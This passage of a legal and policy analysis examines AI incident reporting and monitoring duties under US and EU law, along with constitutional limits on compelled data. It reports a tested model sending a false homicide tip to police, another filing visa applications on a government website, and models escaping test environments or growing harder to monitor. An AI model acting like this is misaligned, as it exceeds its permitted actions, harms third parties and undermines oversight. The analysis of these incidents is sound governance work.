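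A short reporting deadline helps only once the company has detected the incident. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police during a test. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, when neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour deadline would have started. The tip probably wouldn't qualify under SB 53 anyway, since it injured nobody and the model was not deceiving its developer to escape control.

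### California's count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243 addresses something much closer to ordinary consumer harm. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across many interactions. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. The law has no computing-power or revenue threshold, so a small start-up has the same duties as Meta.

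Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, they must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes their protocols. The office will publish the data. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

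The annual count has no denominator, because operators don't have to report how many users they have or how many conversations those users hold.

Even with a user count, the state could not calculate a harm rate from the number of referrals, because a referral is the chatbot's response to danger. A service that ignored every user in crisis would report zero. If another service began offering a helpline number to anyone who seemed sad, its count would rise sharply, though its users might be safer. To interpret the count, the state would also need an estimate of how many conversations called for a referral and how many of those received one.

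In its 2025 orders, the FTC asked several of the same companies for monthly users by age group, the figure California lacks. But the two sets of data will probably cover different periods. The FTC's period ran from 2022 until each company finished responding, while California's first reports will cover 2026. A second FTC order with the same questions could supply figures for the period California's reports cover, if the agency could lawfully share or publish the answers.

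### Could the federal government override the states?

Federal law could override the state duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI that would override conflicting state laws.

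That order doesn't cancel SB 53 or any other state law, because a president can't repeal state law by executive order. Congress could override state law by statute, and a federal agency could do so with a valid regulation if Congress had authorized it. A court could also block a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Companies have to comply with each state requirement until it is overridden or blocked.

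Trump also asked officials to draft a federal law that would replace state AI laws but spare those that protect children. The parts of SB 243 that concern minors might therefore survive a law that overrode SB 53. The referral count covers adults as well, so it is less clear whether it would survive.

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

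### The White House's demands

The White House has also made demands. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That day Trump also told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", hence the name of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced days later.

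The task force used firmer language on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them. In a statement published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the task force's leaders wrote that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". They set no penalty, did not define an incident and cited no statute, and without a legal basis the statement is only a request.

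Companies still have good reasons to comply. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead the task force, and his agency sent its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI five days after the statement. A company that ignored the White House could reasonably worry about what the government would do next. But this pressure depends on who is in office, and a company can't tell in advance which events it must report.

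The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15. The charter gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to design a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards).

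The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued voluntary practices for handling incidents. These practices are the closest thing to a federal design standard for AI logs. According to Hoefer, they define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator has set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and share near-misses, which NHTSA's crash order leaves out.

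The practices concern the training and evaluation of advanced agents, which makes them less useful for monitoring products in use. Control incidents include an agent breaking out of a test environment, but probably not a released chatbot encouraging a user's delusion, because the chatbot may have stayed within every limit its operator set.

In early December the White House attached dates to the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do:

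| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

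These pledges are not law. Stan reports that they are voluntary, although the task force has referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A company that hires its auditor in March will have broken its pledge but will face no fixed penalty.

The companies can also meet the deadline without producing any data, because the accord sets no date for an auditor to finish. The auditors are to check whether systems work as intended, so they could miss harm from a product that works as its designers planned. None of the five commitments requires a company to count users, conversations or injuries.

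The FTC could enforce part of the accord indirectly. If a company told consumers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the agency could treat the claim as deceptive. That would punish the false statement but wouldn't produce the missing audit. The government could also write the commitments into its contracts to buy AI services, making them binding on the companies that sign.

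### Five tests of the existing powers

The table shows what regulators could obtain about a general-purpose chatbot under each instrument. The entries on the FTC and the Defense Production Act are judgments about how far the statutory wording would extend, since no court has decided how either authority applies to AI monitoring.

| Instrument | Existing records | Recurring reports | New studies | Built-in logging | Usage denominators |
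|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC special reports | Yes | Yes, though the 2025 orders were one-time | Probably not | No | Yes, and the 2025 orders asked for users |
| FTC investigative demands | Yes, if relevant to a possible violation | No | No | No | Only figures the company has |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes, for defence purposes | Possible, but Trump revoked the AI duty in 2025 | Probably not | Perhaps, through the power over records | Possible, but Biden's order did not ask |
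| California SB 53 | Through the attorney general | Incidents, and summaries on internal use | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Through the attorney general | Incidents | No | No | No |
| California SB 243 | Through lawsuits | Yearly count of crisis referrals | No | Only enough to count referrals | No |
| White House accord and task force | By request | Incidents, by request | No | By request, for training and testing | No |

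## What does European Union law require AI developers to record and report?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than American law by requiring companies to build automatic logging into AI systems before selling them, but only if the Act classes those systems as high-risk. Amendments in July 2026 delayed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from them. Very little in the Act requires companies to report how much people use their products.

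### Logging before sale

An AI system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products listed in Annex I of the Act, or if its maker intends it for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. A chatbot sold for diagnosis may be high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, but a general chatbot that people happen to ask about drug doses usually isn't high-risk.

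Under Article 12 of the AI Act, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs have to capture events that help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it after sale. Developers must build in logging before sale, which avoids the problem of adding it later to systems the Act covers. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to include logging in the first copy, so an investigator who looks into a later update should have a baseline to compare it with.

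The EU AI Act exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before its duties for such systems apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The 2026 delay to those duties therefore gives companies more time to sell systems that may never be required to keep logs.

Article 12 also doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a police database. Those systems must record the start and end of every use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For the hiring tool, the company has to work out which events are relevant.

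Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. Some harms take longer than six months to discover. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects a woman in January and she learns in September that it favoured men, the employer may have lawfully deleted the January logs in July.

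### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. A provider can't satisfy this duty by waiting for complaints, although a carmaker can satisfy the American crash-reporting order that way.

Unlike a manufacturer under a 522 order, a provider under Article 72 chooses its own questions and methods, and its monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. A hiring-software company could follow a careful monitoring plan without estimating how many qualified applicants its product wrongly rejects.

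Article 73 adds a reporting duty. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits after it becomes aware of the incident:

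- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement"
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

In some cases the reporting deadline runs from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider can file an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it can't alter the system in a way that might obscure the cause, a restriction that would matter for software that a company can overwrite in minutes.

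Deployers must also report serious incidents. Under Article 26, an employer that identifies one must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. This gives the provider information that a chatbot developer usually lacks, because the employer can see what happened to the applicant after the software gave its answer.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act just before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

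| | Original deadline | Position after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex I products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Template for monitoring plans | February 2, 2026, as a binding act | September 2, 2027, as guidance |
| Guidance on incident reports | August 2, 2025 | Same deadline in the text; the Commission published a draft in September 2025 |
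| Enforcement against general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | In force since that date |

The delays formally apply to the part of the Act that contains the logging rules. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they cover only high-risk systems, so in practice they seem to apply from the same dates.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt detailed provisions for monitoring plans, including a list of what each plan must contain (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). Companies will now get guidance instead, three months before the first duties for high-risk systems begin. Guidance can recommend that every provider count its users in the same way, but only a binding template could have required it.

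The incident guidance is also late. The European Commission issued a draft on September 26, 2025, almost eight weeks after the deadline for the final version (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists as one aim an early-warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns".

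### Rules for the most powerful models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, protect them against cyberattack, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents. The Commission's draft incident guidance doesn't address this last duty, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* points out.

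Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with Article 55. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories are expected to gather information on a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. A signatory that runs products on its own model must monitor the model inside those products. Signatories are also expected to give independent evaluators access.

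The code sets the same reporting deadlines as Article 73 for incidents involving infrastructure, deaths and other serious harm, and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Reports should include any patterns connected to the incident that the company found through monitoring, such as data on near misses, which NHTSA refused to collect. But these patterns need to be reported only when they relate to a serious incident, so a chatbot that often recommended dangerous doses but had not yet hurt anyone would not trigger a report under this provision.

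None of these obligations, including those in Article 55, requires a provider to log its model's use. A provider could comply by analysing samples, complaints and outside research.

### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can request information, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

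Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any additional information necessary for assessing the provider's compliance. That is broad enough to cover usage figures in many cases. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's use, and the Commission could reasonably argue that it can't check that assessment without knowing how widely people use the model. A standing demand for quarterly figures would be harder to defend, because each request must state its purpose and relate to compliance.

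Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. For example, the Commission could test how often a model gives a dangerous dose in reply to set questions. This resembles a power to order studies, but the Commission has no clear authority to order a study of the people who use the model.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply or to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91* confirms. Better monitoring might count as a way to reduce risk, though no EU court has decided whether it does. A recall would have little effect on existing copies of an open-weight model.

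### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies received them, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

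In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about break-ins by models during testing were insufficient.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents in which a model escapes a testing environment, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The rules for general-purpose models largely depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, and a model that is still being tested may not meet that condition. The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 refers to risks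 from developing a model as well as from using it, but this answer is weaker if the company never sells that model in Europe.

By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The first formal cases could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

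In September, a spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But so far, the Commission is known to have used its powers only to request information, and its questions about incidents concern tests more than harm to users.

### Does any provision require an exposure figure?

| Provision | Figure on use |
|---|---|
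| Article 12, logging | Start and end of each use, for remote biometric identification only; the log stays with whoever controls it |
| Article 26, deployers | Annual report on use of some biometric systems |
| Article 72, monitoring | None specified |
| Article 73, incident reports | None |
| Article 55 and the code of practice | No regular count |
| Annex XIII, designation of models | Numbers of business users and registered end-users |
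| Article 91, information requests | Whatever the Commission can justify asking for |

Article 26 contains the closest thing to a recurring exposure report. Organisations that use AI to identify people in recorded footage, mainly police forces, must report on that use to the authorities each year. They can leave out sensitive operational data and combine several deployments in one report. They don't have to state the number of searches, so an authority might receive a total, such as 40,000 searches, or only a paragraph of description.

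When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as having systemic risk, Annex XIII of the AI Act has it consider, among other criteria, the number of registered end-users. The Act also presumes that a model has a large impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The legislators therefore recognised that the number of users affects how much harm a model can do, but they used the figure to decide which models to regulate and didn't ask for it again afterward, when it could be used to calculate a rate of harm. EU medical device law does better, because it requires most manufacturers to keep estimating use after sale.

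### User numbers under the Digital Services Act

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The Commission can designate a service with 45 million or more monthly EU users as "very large", which subjects it to heavier duties.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 41 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million in the six months to September. The second figure is well above the threshold, but a service takes on the heavier duties only if the Commission designates it. In late 2025, the Commission was still assessing whether ChatGPT qualified.

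These numbers are a poor denominator for calculating rates of most chatbot harms. They count only people who use search, and someone who discusses suicide with ChatGPT may never trigger a search. They also don't measure how many conversations each person has. If 10 million people stopped using search but kept asking the chatbot for medical advice, the published figure would drop with no reduction in medical risk.

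Designation would give regulators and researchers access to more than a user count. A very large service must assess every year the systemic risks it creates, and the Commission and national regulators can demand data to check its compliance. Approved researchers can also request data to study those risks, and might be able to examine a sample of conversations. How much they could see would depend partly on whether the Commission designated the whole chatbot or only its search function.

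Designation would also affect who enforces the AI Act. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that form part of a designated platform or search engine. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so it already supervises ChatGPT.

### Evidence from 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that companies comply with these duties. They narrowed 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database to 480 by limiting the period to 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases. They then used automated searches for keywords and other details to test each case against nine provisions of the AI Act, EU data-protection law and a voluntary American framework.

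In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, the paper found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Of the incidents judged to fall under Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a formal report. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits.

These percentages don't measure violations of the Act, because the high-risk duties didn't apply to anyone during the period. The incidents also came from around the world, and many companies may have monitored their systems without a journalist mentioning it. A keyword search would also miss any confidential report to a regulator.

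Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others, and suggest that internal monitoring plausibly improves compliance. But the comparison is partly circular, because they used the way a company detected an incident as one of the signs of compliance. A large gap would therefore appear even if monitoring had no other effect. They do caution that 24 cases is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general.

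The study is more useful as evidence about public records, which seldom showed whether a company had been monitoring a system when it failed.

### Too much reporting, or too little?

Companies object that the rules are costly, overlapping and unclear. EU legislators accepted part of this criticism in the 2026 amendments. They said late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", and called for less duplication in testing, documentation and reporting. The amendments also move machinery from the full high-risk regime to its own product law, which must incorporate the logging, monitoring and incident duties, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

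*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* rightly criticises the test for a serious incident as vague and doubts that authorities will apply it uniformly. Suppose a hiring tool ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men. One provider might report a breach of equality law after its first internal analysis, while another might wait for a court to find discrimination. The second provider would appear safer, and both could argue that they had followed the rules.

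Other critics think the rules produce too little usable information. Several civil society groups argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations. National enforcement has also started slowly. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would act as their contact point, a step due in August 2025.

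Reports will also go to different authorities. Suppose one model runs inside a hiring tool, a medical device and its developer's own chatbot, and each product causes a serious incident. The hiring case would normally go to the AI authority in the country where it happened. The patient's injury would go to a device regulator, because Article 73 limits AI Act reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The developer would report the chatbot case to the AI Office. National authorities must pass the incidents they receive under the AI Act to the Commission, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish them or combine them with the injuries reported under device law.

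The two complaints conflict because the Act reduces duplicate paperwork by sending each kind of harm to a single regulator, which makes it harder for anyone to add up the harms from one model. The complaint about cost is weakest for exposure data, since a company that hosts its own model and already has to monitor it could cheaply add a monthly conversation count.

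## What limits do constitutional, privacy and secrecy law place on compelled data?

A regulator with statutory power to demand data still has to respect the Constitution, privacy law and trade secrets. How much these limits matter depends on what it asks for. Suppose an American agency makes two demands of a company whose health chatbot holds 100 million conversations a month:

- a monthly table that gives, for each model version, the number of conversations, the number of known injuries by severity, and the resulting harm rates
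- a random sample of 1,000 conversations about drug doses every month, with users' names removed

The table would probably survive most legal challenges if the agency chooses its categories carefully. The sample is much harder to defend, mainly because of the laws that protect users.

### Searches of company records

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it protects business records as well as homes. But an agency doesn't normally need a warrant to demand records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), salt producers objected to special reports that the FTC had ordered to check whether they were obeying an earlier ruling. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC, holding that an agency can demand information without suspecting a violation, as long as it has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is definite enough, and the information is reasonably relevant.

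Both chatbot demands should pass this test, because the table measures harm within the agency's remit and the sample lets the agency check the company's counts.

The company must also have a chance to object before the government punishes it for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect a hotel's guest register on demand and arrest an owner who refused. The Court held that the owner must first be able to have a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, review the demand. This review is required only if the owner objects, so it need not slow most demands.

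A federal judge in Manhattan applied these principles to platform data in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (Engelmayer, 2019). New York City wanted home-rental platforms to hand over every host's name, address, rentals and payments each month, to help it find illegal short-term rentals. Engelmayer temporarily blocked the law because the platforms had no neutral forum in which to contest a monthly demand, and because the city had not justified asking for nearly everything in their New York databases. Airbnb alone had more than 700,000 bookings in the city in 2016, so at $1,500 for each missing record, the fines for one year could have exceeded $1 billion on the city's first reading of the law. The city had previously sent the two platforms only 15 targeted subpoenas, too few to show that targeted demands don't work.

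The city argued that the data belonged to hosts, who had accepted terms that allowed disclosure to the government. Engelmayer replied that the platforms had their own interest in keeping customer records from competitors and maintaining customers' trust. A chatbot company could therefore object to a demand even if its users had agreed to disclosure.

The monthly table contains no user records, so it avoids most of this problem. The sample covers only 0.001% of the month's conversations, while New York wanted every booking. But one conversation about an overdose can reveal more than a year of rental records would. The agency would have to explain why it needs 1,000 conversations and why it needs them every month.

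### Is AI development a "closely regulated" industry?

Courts give agencies more freedom to inspect "closely regulated" businesses, whose industries have such a long history of close government supervision that owners can't expect much privacy. The Supreme Court has recognised four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. In *Patel* it refused to add hotels. An agency can inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant or prior review if the inspections are necessary to serve a substantial government interest and the law authorising them limits inspectors' discretion.

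Lower courts have treated other industries, including trucking, as closely regulated. Truck drivers have had to log their working hours since the 1930s, and paper logs are easy to falsify. In 2012 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require electronic logging devices, which record driving time and the truck's approximate location. Independent drivers challenged the resulting rule, but a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld it in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. US Department of Transportation* (2016). The judges reasoned that even if recording this data was a search, it was reasonable in such a closely regulated industry.

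That ruling is the best precedent for automatic logs, but it depends on trucking's history of regulation. Fishing is also heavily regulated, but two of the judges who struck down a rule requiring location trackers on charter boats thought hourly tracking very likely violated the Fourth Amendment.

AI development probably doesn't qualify as a closely regulated industry, because it lacks a long history of supervision. The few statutes that apply are recent, and California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. In *Patel*, the justices noted that hotels, unlike the four recognised industries, pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. The government could argue that the most powerful AI models do pose such a risk. That argument seems plausible for models that could help someone build a weapon, but weak for an ordinary chatbot. A company that sells its chatbot as a medical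 device would have a weaker privacy claim, because lower courts have treated drug manufacturing as closely regulated.

The label makes little practical difference for the two demands here. It mainly helps an agency by letting it skip prior review, which is useful when evidence might disappear quickly. An agency that wants a table of last month's injuries can wait while a judge hears an objection.

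### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies argue that a compulsory report is speech. Judges choose among three tests:

- *Strict scrutiny*: the government must show that the demand is the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
- *Intermediate scrutiny*, for commercial speech: the demand must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
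- *The Zauderer test*, from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising: the government can require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own product, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

The choice often decides the case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a California law that required large social media companies to report on content moderation twice a year to the state attorney general, who would publish the reports. Companies had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. The court held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on contested political questions. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them.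 The ruling covered the statistics as well as the definitions, so an agency can't make a disclosure about a controversial category factual just by asking for numbers.

The same court was much more receptive to a reporting law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025). Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report to a state agency when they raise the price of certain drugs by 10% or more in a year. The reports must include figures such as prices and sales revenue, and explain the reasons for the increase. The majority opinion, by Judge Lucy Koh, treated the reports as commercial speech about particular products and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a commentary on appeals published by Part of the Appeal, concludes that in the Ninth Circuit a law requiring reports to the government now faces strict scrutiny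 only if it requires a political or ideological statement.

Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the required explanation, which he considered non-commercial speech, but he accepted the demands for prices and total sales revenue. A table of conversations and hospital visits should therefore be safe under either judge's view, but the two would have disagreed about an order to explain why the harm rate rose. A column headed "misinformation" would be riskier still. The company might also object that reporting "harm" means admitting its product injured people. The agency could avoid this objection by asking for injuries reported after use, without requiring the company to accept that the chatbot caused them.

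#### Reporting to an agency and publishing to the world

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data on their websites. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal treated the summaries as a direct disclosure to the public rather than a report to the government. Under *Stolfi*, such a disclosure would normally face strict scrutiny unless it is commercial speech. Bernal thought the summaries probably were commercial speech, because consumers could use them to choose between AI models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny.

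xAI came fairly close to winning this part of the case. Bernal found that it had shown a "distinct possibility" of success, as quoted by MLex (2026), but not the likelihood needed for an injunction. He had too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary. xAI appealed and filed its opening brief in May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief on the other side of the public debate, arguing that AI companies control information that users need to make informed choices.

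One California climate law requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended the second law during an appeal but let the first proceed, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). This also fits the idea that figures are easier to compel than assessments, although a temporary order is weak evidence for it.

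So the agency would have a stronger legal case for collecting the monthly table itself than for making the company post it on its home page. If the agency collected the figures and published them, the speech would be the agency's own, and the company's main objection would be loss of secrecy.

The conversation sample raises a different speech problem. Handing over existing records doesn't make a company express an opinion, but users may stop asking about abortion or politics if they know an official might read their chats. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the names confidential, but it demanded them from every charity and seldom used them. The ruling shows that a promise of confidentiality may not be enough to justify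 bulk collection, though judges might not extend the ruling to chatbot users, who aren't joining a group.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and it objected when Congress allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use them to assess competitors' applications. The result depended on the legal protections in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

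| Date of submission | Promise in the law | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | None | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency would keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data under stated conditions | No |

Advance notice weakens a takings claim because judges ask whether the owner reasonably expected the information to stay secret. If a statute enacted in January requires the agency to publish conversation counts, a company that submits its March count can hardly claim that it expected secrecy. The government would face a stronger claim if it published figures that the FTC had collected under a promise to release only aggregates. Judges also consider the economic loss and the character of the government's action.

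Developers have a good argument that their position differs from Monsanto's, because Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data, and nobody needs a federal licence to release a chatbot. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court stressed this exchange and distinguished selling ordinary goods from receiving a special government benefit. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the tobacco companies knew about the law in advance.

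In *Stolfi*, the Oregon agency could publish a trade secret if the public interest required it. Koh and Bea agreed that the drug companies' takings claim failed. Bea reasoned that the companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy because the state had long had a public-interest exception. PhRMA (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision and complained that it meant drug companies could never bring such a claim. This complaint somewhat overstates the ruling, because the companies had challenged the exception as a whole and Oregon had never used it.

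An agency could win in court and still publish very little if it has to examine thousands of trade secret claims. In Oregon, manufacturers had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, or more than four per report, and the state had not published any information that a company claimed as secret. NHTSA limits this problem by naming three fields in its crash reports that companies may ask to keep confidential.

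AI developers will also have to be specific about what is secret. Bernal rejected xAI's takings claim at the preliminary stage because the company described the industry in general terms and did not identify what was unusual about its own datasets. A company that objected to the monthly table would need to show, for example, how a competitor could profit from knowing that version 4 held 60 million conversations.

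The conversation sample may contain other people's secrets, such as a customer's unpublished research. That customer may never have heard of the reporting law, so notice to the developer would do little to defeat the customer's claim. The agency could reduce this risk by excluding business accounts, but it would then learn nothing about how the chatbot behaves when people use it at work.

### Users' rights in American law

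The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, restricts what online services may give the government. It covers services offered to the public that let users send and receive electronic messages, such as email, and services that store or process data for customers. A covered company can't give the government message contents or records about a particular customer unless the customer consents, the government uses the legal process set out in the Act, or another exception applies.

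For the contents of messages, that process is normally a search warrant. The Act's text would let the government obtain some stored messages with a subpoena or court order, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email. Police get a warrant by showing probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. An agency that wants to estimate how often a chatbot gives the wrong dose has no suspected crime on which to base a warrant. Removing names from the 1,000 conversations wouldn't solve this, because the remaining text is still message contents. The Act should not apply to the monthly table, because the table doesn't describe any particular customer.

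Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbot logs. A straightforward argument for coverage is that users send text to a company that stores and processes it for them. The main argument against is that a chatbot user is writing to the company's own system, whereas an email provider carries a message to someone else. The Act lets an intended recipient consent to disclosure, so a developer that counts as the recipient could agree to hand over the chats.

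Another gap is that the rules for storage and processing services protect contents only if the company isn't authorised to access them for other purposes. A developer that trains new models on users' conversations arguably has that authority. Two people using the same chatbot could then have different protection if only one had opted out of training.

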